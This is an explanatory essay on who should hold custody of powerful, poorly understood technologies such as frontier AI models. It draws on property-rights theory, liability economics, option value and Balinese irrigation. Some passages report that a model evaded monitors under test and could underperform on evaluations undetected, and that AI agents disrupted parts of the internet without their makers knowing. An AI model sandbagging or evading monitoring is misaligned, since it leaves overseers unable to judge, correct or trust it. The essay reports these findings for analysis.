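# Public, community and private stewardship of powerful technologies that their custodians do not fully understand

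## What does it mean to have custody of a technology nobody fully understands?

Custody of a technology is the effective power to run it, change it, control access to it, release it and shut it down. Stewardship is custody exercised on behalf of other people, to whom the holder is accountable. Both terms apply to dams and vaccine strains as well as computer programs. Custody has become a pressing issue with advanced artificial intelligence because a few companies hold frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, that they can operate and sell but cannot fully explain. Physically, a model is little more than a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

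### Custody as a bundle of powers

*Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (Schlager and Ostrom, 1992) describes ownership as a bundle of rights that different people can hold separately, although everyday talk treats it as all or nothing. The paper is about fisheries, where researchers had used the term "common property" for waters that a government owned, waters that a village defended and waters that belonged to nobody. It distinguishes five rights, which carry over to an AI model roughly as follows.

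| Right | In a fishery | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Entering the fishing ground | Sending the model requests, through an app or a programming interface |
| Withdrawal | Taking fish | Keeping and using the text, code or analysis that comes back |
| Management | Deciding how, when and where people may fish, and improving the ground | Retraining the model, setting its safeguards and usage rules, starting and stopping it |
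| Exclusion | Deciding who may enter | Deciding which customers, researchers or governments may reach the model or its weights |
| Alienation | Selling or leasing the rights of management and exclusion | Selling the model, or licensing someone else to control it |

Access and withdrawal let people use a resource under rules that somebody else has made. Management, exclusion and the right to sell or lease those two powers give people control over the rules themselves, a difference Schlager and Ostrom regard as crucial. Holders of salmon and herring permits in Alaska may fish, and may even sell their permits, but they have no direct part in setting the rules of the fishery. Schlager and Ostrom call such people authorized users. A claimant also has management, a proprietor has management and exclusion, and an owner has all three. On this scale, a chatbot subscriber is an authorized user and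 the company that runs the chatbot is an owner.

The scale fits AI imperfectly in one respect, because a model can be copied. A fisher who sells the right to manage a fishing ground no longer has that right, but a company that releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, keeps full use of its own copy. It loses the power to exclude anyone, and with it the power to shut the model down, since it cannot reach the copies on other people's machines. Each person who downloads the model gains management of only their own copy.

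A licence may forbid certain uses of those copies, but legal rights can differ a good deal from the rights people exercise in practice. Schlager and Ostrom call rights de jure if a court would probably uphold them, and de facto if people exercise them without official recognition. The state of Maine has owned the lobster grounds off its coast since its founding, and anyone with a licence may legally fish them. Before 1920, however, the lobstermen of each harbour decided who could fish the waters they considered theirs, and cut the traps of intruders. They acted as proprietors, although the law made them only authorized users. Custody, in the sense of effective power, depends on what people can do in practice. A thief who copies a model's weights has custody of that copy, while a ministry with legal authority over a model it cannot inspect or stop has very little custody of it.

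### What "not understanding" can mean

A custodian may not understand a technology's mechanism (how it produces its results), its capabilities (what it can do) or its consequences (what will happen once people use it widely). These gaps do not always occur together. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes in connection with AI that engineers ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) takes the example of the motor car in 1908 from the British scholar David Collingridge. A competent mechanic could explain that car, but nobody could foresee what it would do to the air. Custodians of frontier AI models face all three gaps at once.

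Developers do not fully understand how a language model answers a question because nobody writes the rules it follows. They start with a network of random weights, feed it enormous quantities of text, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly so that the network better predicts the next word. After many repetitions the network predicts well, and further training on graded tasks turns it into an assistant. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, but they do not choose the resulting weights. Hyperdimensional compares the model to a plant that people grow rather than a bridge that they build.

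Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which computations inside a neural network produce which behaviour, and in late 2026 researchers in the field disagree about how much progress they have made. The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small calculation that gives a stronger or weaker signal depending on its input. Researchers had long found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, "superposition", was that a network short of neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts, which would make reading neurons one at a time close to hopeless. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread this evidence.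 He now thinks the InceptionV1 neuron responds to a pointed V shape that cats' faces and car fronts share.

In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, in which near 90% of "neuron poles" (the two directions in which a neuron can respond) have one main function and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the debate, thezvi cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable, and they do describe different models. The 70% figure is a fairer comparison because it comes from the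 same model as the 1.7%, and with a random sample of 500 its margin of error is only about four points either way. Its weakness is the definition of one main meaning, which Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks is too loose.

Even a correct label for every neuron would leave much unexplained, because behaviour comes from neurons in combination. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks, which together could form part of a plan that nobody would guess from either label. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. No agreed unit exists for "inner workings", so Hilton's number is a judgement more than a measurement. It is still compatible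 with Cammarata's, just as a reader may look up most of the words in a foreign book and not follow its argument. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and outsiders cannot tell whether the methods work on the leading companies' own models, whose designs are secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) nevertheless expects at least some of the work to carry over.

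Developers have an easier way to see what a model is doing. Many frontier models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or a second AI system can read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) called this a new opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile. Two OpenAI reports from 2026 support the warning. In September, the *Safety overview* for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* forecast that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent, but called the measures behind the forecast imperfect.

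A developer gains little by publishing such findings about its own product, which makes them easier to believe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests models before their release, has come to a similar view. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from that testing that several of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how far people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

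Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and they are running out of tests that are hard enough. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 99% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity). Scores this close to the maximum give a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound, and nobody can use these tests to rank the next model against this one.

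Low test scores can also mislead. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to underperform on tests, could do so without being detected. An earlier paper by Elhage and colleagues, which testingthewaters quotes, observes that creators and users routinely discover new capabilities, including harmful ones, years after a large model is trained.

Custodians do not fully understand these technologies, but they know more about them than the public does. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, a Turkish report relaying the American outlet Axios, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as having unreleased models far more advanced than the ones they offer, and as struggling to control them. The claim comes from unnamed sources. If it is true, the public knows much less than these companies do about what AI can currently do.

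Even custodians who fully understood what a technology can do would not know what its consequences will be. OpenAI knows that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Whether the world's computers become more or less secure depends on who gets the model first, how quickly the owners of old systems repair them and what rival companies release, and nobody can determine any of that from the model's weights or test scores. Custodians can even miss consequences as they happen. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from leading firms disrupted parts of the public internet, often without the companies knowing.

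### The dilemma of control

The classic account of ignorance about a technology's consequences is Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. Early on, people can change it but do not know what to change. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The motor car, for example, was easy to change in 1908, but once other technologies had come to depend on it, changing the car meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that control requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support.

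Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he focused on making mistakes easy to discover and undo. He called decisions that allow this corrigible. According to Genus and Stirling, his methods include keeping several technical options open, which a system of many small units does better than one that depends on a few very large ones. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of the harm, which Collingridge rules out. Croy argues that people can predict to some degree in most real cases. His more modest advice is to make sure that at least some of the options under development are corrigible.

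Somebody has to choose the first custodian of a new technology while people know little about it, and customers, suppliers, laws and careers then grow up around that custodian. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone once strangers have downloaded them, whereas a holder who has kept them closed can still publish them later. But a single holder on whom everyone has come to depend is also hard to replace, so Collingridge's interest in keeping options open counts against that arrangement too. His reasoning does not settle who should come first, but it suggests asking, for every candidate, who would notice if the choice proved mistaken and how hard it would be to move the technology elsewhere.

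### Who can be a custodian

In community custody, a defined group of people who use a technology or live with its effects hold it and make its rules themselves. Schlager and Ostrom describe cod fishers in Newfoundland who allocate places for their traps by lottery. Only fishers from the local community may enter the lottery or sit on the committee that runs it. Ostrom drew her design principles for lasting common institutions from groups like these.

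Public custody is custody by a state or a public body, as when a government agency runs a reactor or a national laboratory keeps a dangerous pathogen. Officials make decisions about the technology, working under ministers, legislatures and courts. A technology held by a publicly traded company is not in public custody in this sense.

In commercial custody, the holder is a company whose investors expect a return, as with OpenAI and Astra. Contracts govern users' access and withdrawal, and the company's executives and board keep the power to change the model, choose who may use it and withdraw it.

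Real cases mix these forms. The Turkish government leases the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon to a cooperative of fishers from three adjacent villages, who patrol its boundary and chase off intruders but cannot sell their rights. State law forbids fishing around Monhegan Island in Maine from 25 June to 1 January, and the state enforces the ban. The islanders patrol the waters for the rest of the year. Custody of a technology is divided when one party holds it but needs another's agreement before taking certain steps with it. AISI's testing of models before release does not divide custody as long as the developer may release a model whatever the institute finds.

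### What a custodian owes

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a narrower meaning than in common usage, where the word can describe almost anything people like in an institution. The actor, such as an official, agency or company, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, including fines, resignation, bad publicity or a veto of its decision. The forum doesn't have to impose these itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave the penalty to parliament. But Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, because this distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment.

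Transparency alone is therefore not accountability. When OpenAI publishes the finding that Astra is harder to monitor, it supplies information, but accountability begins only if a particular body can question the company about the finding and the company can face consequences for its answer. Consultation is not accountability either, because it gives users a say before a decision, while Bovens's forum judges conduct afterward.

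A custodian can report only what it knows, so ignorance of the technology weakens accountability at its first step. A forum that asks why a model behaved as it did may be told, truthfully, that nobody can tell, and Bovens's definition of accountability does not say what should happen then.

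## Why does not understanding a technology change who should hold it?

If everyone knew how a technology would behave, it would matter much less who held it. A government could write down what the holder must do in every situation and withhold payment for any failure, as easily with a company as with its own staff. Ownership matters when nobody can write instructions that complete, because the holder decides whatever they leave out.

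### Gaps in the contract

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. With a complete contract, they argue, both choices lead to the same result. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can list every situation in advance. The facility's owner decides whatever the contract leaves out, a power economists call the residual right of control. Regulating a private owner does not remove the problem, because any regulatory policy can also be read as an incomplete contract. A company that holds a regulated AI model still decides whatever the regulation omits.

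Hart and colleagues' main example is a prison whose manager can work on two kinds of idea. Some save money but lower quality in ways the contract doesn't forbid, such as hiring cheaper guards. Others raise quality, such as making the building more secure. A private manager who owns the prison can approve his own savings and keep the money, while the public bears the loss of quality. To be paid for an improvement, he has to negotiate with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of idea. He and the government bargain over each idea's net value, so any loss of quality counts against a saving, but he gets at most half of the gain.

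The table shows how much each dollar of gain or loss counts for the person making the effort. The symbol λ is the share of an idea's value that the government cannot obtain without the manager who had the idea. It runs from 0, for a manager anyone could replace, to 1.

| | Cost saved | Quality lost through the saving | Quality gained through improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1 | −1 | 1 |
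| Private owner | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Public manager | λ/2 | −λ/2 | λ/2 |

A private owner cuts costs too far and improves quality too little, while a public manager does too little of both. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be higher or lower. Public ownership is clearly better when cutting costs destroys almost as much value as it saves and either quality improvements matter little or public managers have nearly as much reason as private owners to make them. Private ownership is clearly better when cutting costs does little damage, as in rubbish collection.

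For a frontier AI model, shortening the safety tests before a release is a harmful way to cut costs, and inventing a better safeguard is an improvement. Both could matter enormously, so the theory does not clearly favor public or private ownership. Hart and colleagues concluded the same about hospitals, where they thought innovation was very valuable and cost-cutting very damaging. They also assumed that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the money saved. If a skipped test led to a catastrophe, that assumption would fail, and a private owner's indifference to lost quality would do more harm than it does in their model.

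Competition can correct a private owner if customers buy the service directly and can judge its quality, because they will pay less for a worse one. Patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. Users of an AI model can judge whether its answers are useful, but they probably cannot judge how likely it is to cause a disaster, and many of the victims might never have been customers.

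The argument for public ownership also has a weakness when nobody understands the technology. Hart and colleagues assume that the government and the manager can both see how much a saving reduces quality, even if they could not prove it in court. The public manager takes the damage into account because the government official can see it. If the official cannot see it, the middle column of the table becomes zero for the public manager too, and he would cut less than a private owner only because he gains less from any saving. Public custody of a poorly understood technology therefore needs officials who can recognise when a manager's proposed saving would reduce safety.

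Two of the paper's shorter examples make a stronger case for public custody. The first is foreign policy, which a government changes whenever the world changes. A private foreign ministry could demand payment for each new instruction. The custodian of a poorly understood technology would also need new instructions whenever people learned more about it. In the second example, nuclear weapons, a government can immediately dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a private holder to clearly breach the contract, and by then it might be too late. The power to act on suspicion is useful when proof is hard to get, although officials can also use it on suspicions that are mistaken or self-serving. Hart and colleagues nevertheless favour private companies for making weapons, because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and check that it does.

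Data law shows why residual control matters. Companies often find uses for personal data that nobody foresaw when they collected it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), American law largely lets the company decide about such uses, while the European Union's data protection law gives the person concerned more say. The two systems produce persistently different results because a company cannot bargain with millions of people. If bargaining cost nothing, whoever valued the data most would buy the right to it under either system. The typical failure under American law is that companies exploit the unforeseen uses, while under European law it is that people grow tired of consent requests.

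### Harm larger than the holder can pay for

Liability law covers some of the gaps in contracts by making whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed why this fails when the responsible party is "judgment proof", meaning that the harm exceeds what it owns. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost $100,000 like one that would cost $30,000, since they lose everything in either case. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, even if society would be better off without it, and then spend too little on making it safe.

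Suppose that releasing an AI model would earn a company $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm (the probability multiplied by the loss) is $5 billion, which is more than the release would earn, so society should refuse. But a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion and it releases the model.

The same calculation works for any custodian that cares only about its own gains and losses. It releases the model if its benefit exceeds the probability of disaster times its own loss. With a benefit of $2 billion and a 1% risk, it refuses only if it would lose more than $200 billion, and a company can lose that much only if it is worth that much. A community with almost no assets can pay little in damages, but it may suffer the harm directly, in lives, health and homes. If it bears a share *s* of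 the harm, its expected loss is *s* × $5 billion, so it refuses only if *s* is more than 40%.

| Custodian | Its own loss in a disaster | Expected loss at a 1% risk | Decision | Highest risk it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $500 billion | $5 billion | Refuse | 0.4% |
| Company worth $50 billion | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | Release | 4% |
| Company worth $300 billion | $300 billion | $3 billion | Refuse | 0.67% |
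| Community bearing 10% of the harm | $50 billion | $0.5 billion | Release | 4% |
| Community bearing 60% of the harm | $300 billion | $3 billion | Refuse | 0.67% |

A village below a dam could easily bear more than 40% of the harm if the dam burst. A community that held a frontier AI model probably would not, because the model could do damage anywhere in the world. The 40% threshold depends on the community receiving the whole $2 billion. If it received a tenth of that, it would refuse if its share of the harm were above 4%. Communities are therefore most cautious about technologies whose dangers are local and whose profits go elsewhere, and they may refuse technologies that would benefit everyone else.

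AI companies differ widely in how large a liability they could pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which of them would be bankrupted by a liability of $20 billion, which he took to be roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He thought bankruptcy extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and likely for start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because either might have raised the money from investors. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. His financial figures date from mid-2025, and the leading start-ups have grown enormously since then. Inability to pay remains a serious problem among small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young firms that offer automated legal help to thousands of users and could not pay for a fraction of the damage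 from a systematic error.

An AI company with a high market value may still be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster, because much of that value lies in its staff, its algorithms and the profits investors hope for, none of which victims can easily collect. But the owners would lose that value if the company collapsed, which gives them some reason to be careful.

Shavell found the problem less severe where companies are liable only for negligence. A company that takes proper care then owes nothing, so care can be worthwhile even for a company that could not pay for the whole harm. But a court can apply this rule only if it knows what proper care is, and no settled standard exists for a technology that its own makers cannot explain. Compulsory insurance is another remedy, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that requiring it can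 keep out parties with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile.

### What officials stand to lose

A government that served its citizens perfectly would make the same calculation as a community. If its citizens received the full $2 billion and it ignored harm to foreigners, it would release the model unless its own country bore more than 40% of the harm. In practice, the decision also depends on what the officials making it would personally gain or lose.

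Hart and colleagues first assume an official who acts entirely in society's interest, then drop that assumption. In their model, a corrupt politician always prefers to privatise a prison, even if that is bad for society, because only the private buyer will pay a bribe. The buyer expects half of the total gain from running the prison and will pay up to that amount, whereas a would-be public warden has no job security until there is a contract and so will pay nothing. Politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs are biased towards keeping the service in state hands, which makes that easier. Lazy politicians write bad contracts and fail to enforce them, which counts against privatisation.

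This analysis covers what officials gain from choosing a custodian, but not what they lose when a technology in their own custody causes a disaster, which may be very little. Suppose a disaster would end an official's career and cost them $5 million. If the risk of disaster is 1%, the official's expected loss is $50,000, whether the public would lose $5 billion or $500 billion. An official who expects a promotion worth $100,000 from a successful release has reason to approve it. One who would get no credit for success has reason to refuse even a release that is almost certainly safe. If the harm is likely to appear only after the official has left office, the personal loss may be close to zero.

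Theory gives no general reason to expect states to be more careful or more reckless than companies. Shavell suggests criminal penalties, including prison, for people whom financial penalties cannot deter. The same reasoning applies to officials and company executives, who may have far less to lose than the public.

### The value of waiting

The custodians in the example could only release the model or refuse, but they might also wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision cannot be undone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land and two periods of time. A planner who builds on the land now is stuck with the buildings. A planner who preserves it will know by the second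 period whether building or preservation is worth more, and can still choose either. Waiting adds the following to the value of preserving the land:

E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*])

*D* and *P* are the second-period values of development and preservation, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average result if the planner chooses after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing now on the basis of averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. Even a planner indifferent to risk should count this difference.

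In the invented example, suppose that a year of research would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce its earnings from $2 billion to $1.8 billion. Releasing now costs society $3 billion on average, and never releasing the model earns nothing. Waiting gives a 99% chance of earning $1.8 billion safely, which is worth about $1.78 billion, so it is the best option for society. The company worth $50 billion would also wait, since releasing now is worth only $1.5 billion to it after its expected loss. But it would release now if the delay cost it more than about $0.48 billion, for example because a rival would take a quarter of its customers. Waiting would still be better for society in that case. A custodian protected from competition can therefore wait for research results when a company racing its rivals would not.

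Waiting has no value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Fisher makes this point, and the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a separate condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Even when research continues, weak tests may not make waiting worthwhile. Suppose that the year's research raises no false alarms but finds only half of the dangerous models. A model that passes then has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and its expected harm of $2.5 billion still exceeds the $1.8 billion it would earn. Society should refuse the model even though it passed, so the year of waiting has gained nothing. In this example, waiting has value only if the research finds more than about 64% of dangerous models. That condition may be hard to meet, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected.

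Some knowledge comes only from using a technology. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, compares waiting with a small trial that costs money but teaches the company something while leaving it free to abandon the project. A custodian of a model can run a similar trial by giving a few users access that it can withdraw. Publishing the weights would not work as a trial, since nobody can recall the copies. A trial is also worthwhile only if the harm it could cause is limited, which is hard to promise for a model whose abilities nobody knows.

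Waiting can also be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of running existing models. Pausing development removes the first danger during the pause, but the second continues every month. Gan also finds that doing all the safety research at the start is not always best, because later research may be more productive. But research done too late cannot protect anyone from models that people have already used.

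### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

All of these calculations need a probability, but the 1% in the example is invented, and no real custodian could replace it with a measured figure. Missing data is only part of the problem. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), which is about people who make major personal decisions on an AI system's advice, argues that some outcomes are more than unknown facts that better prediction could supply, because living through them changes what people value. It warns against treating this radical uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty. Assigning 1% to a disaster that nobody has imagined could likewise make a guess look like a measurement.

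Shavell's argument holds up fairly well against the objection because the bias he describes has the same direction at every probability. In the example, society should refuse at any risk above 0.4%, but the company worth $50 billion refuses only above 4%. We can see that the company's limit is ten times too high without knowing the true probability, because the harm is ten times its assets. The company also gains nothing from finding out whether a disaster would cost $60 billion or $5 trillion, since it would lose the same $50 billion either way. A custodian with too little at stake is therefore likely to stay more ignorant than it needs to be. The argument does not establish whether a particular model should be released.

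The account of incomplete contracts can explain why residual control matters without a probability of disaster, because it relies only on the fact that people cannot foresee every situation. Its comparison of public and private owners is more vulnerable, because it assumes that both sides can see quality and correctly predict how they will bargain over it. Arrow and Fisher's result is partly vulnerable too. Waiting to learn never has a negative value, whatever the probabilities, but nobody can calculate whether that value exceeds the losses from delay without at least a rough idea of those probabilities.

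Another reply is to look for rules that work across a range of possibilities. Gan imagines a regulator of AI development that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than a year. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Gan therefore asks for a rule that works at every rate of progress the regulator cannot rule out. In his illustrative scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research must halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, that takes at least 17.2 months at the rate he assumes, and the deadline allows 30. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes.

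Those figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurement. The method is still useful because the regulator does not need a probability, only a minimum rate of progress in safety research that it can defend. However, if nobody can rule out that such research achieves almost nothing, no rule can guarantee both promises.

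## What can local and collective knowledge tell a custodian?

A custodian who lacks the figures for a calculation can still ask the people who use a technology or live near it. Local knowledge is what these people learn from their experience in a particular place. Collective knowledge is what a group knows once its members combine their partial knowledge. Advocates of community custody rely on both because they expect the people closest to a technology to notice things that officials and executives miss.

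### Knowledge that nobody can collect

The economist Hayek made the classic version of this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), a criticism of central planning. He reasoned that even if planners could pick the best experts, they would lack most of what they needed, because there is scientific knowledge and there is also knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which road floods or which machine is standing idle. Almost everyone knows something of this sort that nobody else does, and in Hayek's view they can use it only if they are free to make the decisions that depend on it.

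Hayek used this to argue for markets rather than communities. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. But a price reflects only the costs someone has to pay. A farmer whose insects spread to the next field pays nothing for the neighbour's loss, so neither can tell from the price of rice when to plant.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that states simplify what they govern so that officials can count, tax and manage it, and that the simplified picture omits practical skill that people have built up over years and often cannot put into words. He called this skill *metis*, from the Greek. People may reliably follow a good rule that they cannot state, so an official who asks them for a written explanation will learn less than they know. Scott thought large companies simplify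 in much the same way, so his argument gives no reason to prefer commercial custodians to public ones.

### The water temples of Bali

Rice farmers in Bali manage their water through *subaks*, associations of farmers who share a source of irrigation. Subaks, which have existed since the eleventh century, choose their planting dates by consensus. When several subaks share a supply, their representatives meet at a water temple. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes ten subaks below the Manuaba weir, with about 350 hectares of terraces, that meet at a temple once a year to agree on a cropping pattern.

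Planting dates affect both water supply and pests. Fields need the most water when farmers first flood them, so if everyone plants together, the farmers at the bottom of the slope may run short. If neighbours plant at different times, insects and rats can move from one growing crop to the next. When farmers across a wide area leave their fields fallow together, the pests starve. In field data, pest losses were around 1% with synchronised harvests and 50% or more with continual cropping.

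Lansing and Miller reduce the problem to two farmers, one of whom is upstream and has first claim on the water. Suppose that each could harvest 100 sacks of rice. If they plant on the same date, the downstream farmer loses 30 sacks for lack of water. If they plant on different dates, pests take 20 sacks from each. (The figures are invented, but the reasoning is Lansing and Miller's.)

| | Upstream farmer | Downstream farmer | Total |
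|---|---|---|---|
| Different dates | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Same date | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| Same date, with the water loss shared equally | 85 | 85 | 170 |

The downstream farmer prefers different planting dates, which yield 80 sacks instead of 70, although they reduce the two farmers' combined harvest. The upstream farmer can win agreement to a shared date by letting more water through, and still harvest five sacks more than if they planted separately. If pests took 40 sacks from each farmer instead of 20, the downstream farmer would choose the same date even without the extra water. Worse pests could therefore raise the total harvest from 160 sacks to 170.

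The farmers' worries broadly fit this account. In a 1998 survey of 150 farmers in ten subaks, those in the middle and lower parts of a subak worried almost entirely about water, while those at the top worried about pests roughly as much as water.

In the 1970s the government, on the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, required Balinese farmers to grow new high-yielding rice two or three times a year. The subaks lost the right to set their own schedules. By 1977 farmers had planted the new rice on 70% of the terraces in southern Bali. Harvests rose at first, but within two years agricultural workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and a rapid increase in pests, according to *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017). Officials introduced a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus attacked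 it. They then chose a variety that resisted the virus, and a fungus attacked that one. Output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost almost the whole crop.

Many farmers asked to return to the old system. Experts at the irrigation project took this for religious conservatism, according to a university teaching case by Wei and colleagues, and official reports had mentioned the temples only as a "rice cult". The anthropologist Stephen Lansing, who began studying the temples' role in irrigation in 1983, tried to persuade development officials that the rituals also managed the ecology of the fields. The officials went ahead with their plan anyway, according to the National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets*.

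The collapse alone does not prove that the farmers were right about the schedule, because the government had changed the rice, the chemicals and the timing together. The recovery is better evidence. Lansing's *Balinese Irrigation* reports that in the season that began in September 1988, the ten Manuaba subaks planted a new high-yielding variety on a synchronised schedule, harvested 6.5 tons per hectare and lost less than 1% to pests. Since they had kept modern rice but changed the timing back, timing is the more likely cause, although the variety was not the one that had failed earlier. In 1985, the public works department in Tabanan, the island's largest rice-growing district, had already blamed continuous and uncoordinated planting.

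### Testing the temples by simulation

Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer tested the temples' role with a computer simulation of 172 subaks along the Oos and Petanu rivers, which they published in 1993. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo, describes how it worked. For each subak and each month, the program calculated rainfall, river flow, demand for water, rice growth and the number of pests, including those that spread from neighbouring subaks. To check the program, Kremer entered real rainfall and the schedules the subaks had followed, then compared the simulated harvests with the real ones.

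Over two harvests in 1989, the correlation between simulated and actual yields was about 0.90, so the simulation accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in yields. This result is weaker evidence about farming without coordination, because some of the subaks (Balinese irrigation associations) in the test, including those at Manuaba, had by then returned to synchronised planting.

Lansing and Kremer then compared seven ways of managing the watershed, from a single schedule for all 172 subaks to a separate one for each. Separate schedules chosen at random produced an average harvest of 4.9 tons per hectare. A single schedule suppressed pests but caused water shortages. The temples' pattern, in which clusters of subaks planted together, gave the best results with both traditional and modern rice, according to *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 *Boston Globe* article that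 the irrigation research institute IWMI reprinted.

Lansing and Kremer also asked how such a pattern could have arisen without a designer. They gave the simulated subaks random schedules. At the end of each year, each subak copied the schedule of whichever of its four nearest neighbours had the best harvest, if that harvest was better than its own. Over hundreds of runs, the schedules settled within ten simulated years into patterns that matched the real ones. *Coordination in irrigation systems* (2006), a re-analysis of the original program, found this result sensitive to assumptions about pests and about how farmers decide. This sensitivity mainly weakens the explanation of how the temple pattern began, but the comparison of schedules also depends on the assumptions about pests.

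The 2017 study by Lansing and colleagues used a simpler model with 10,000 farms on a grid. Harvests rose quickly when farmers copied either their most successful neighbour or the majority around them, but copying a random neighbour worked less well. When water and pests were about equally troublesome, the resulting patchwork of schedules closely resembled satellite images from six parts of Bali. Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that similar patchworks can have other causes.

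Balinese farmers knew about pests. Traditional manuscripts mention them, and recordings of meetings between subaks show that upstream leaders were more willing to synchronise their schedules when they feared an outbreak. But no farmer had to understand the whole watershed for the schedules to work across it. Outsiders could easily miss the system because it had no written plan or chief engineer to consult. Farmers had complained for years, but the Asian Development Bank began to listen only after Lansing and Kremer built the simulation, which put the farmers' case in a form the bank's staff would accept. The bank later admitted its error.

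### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

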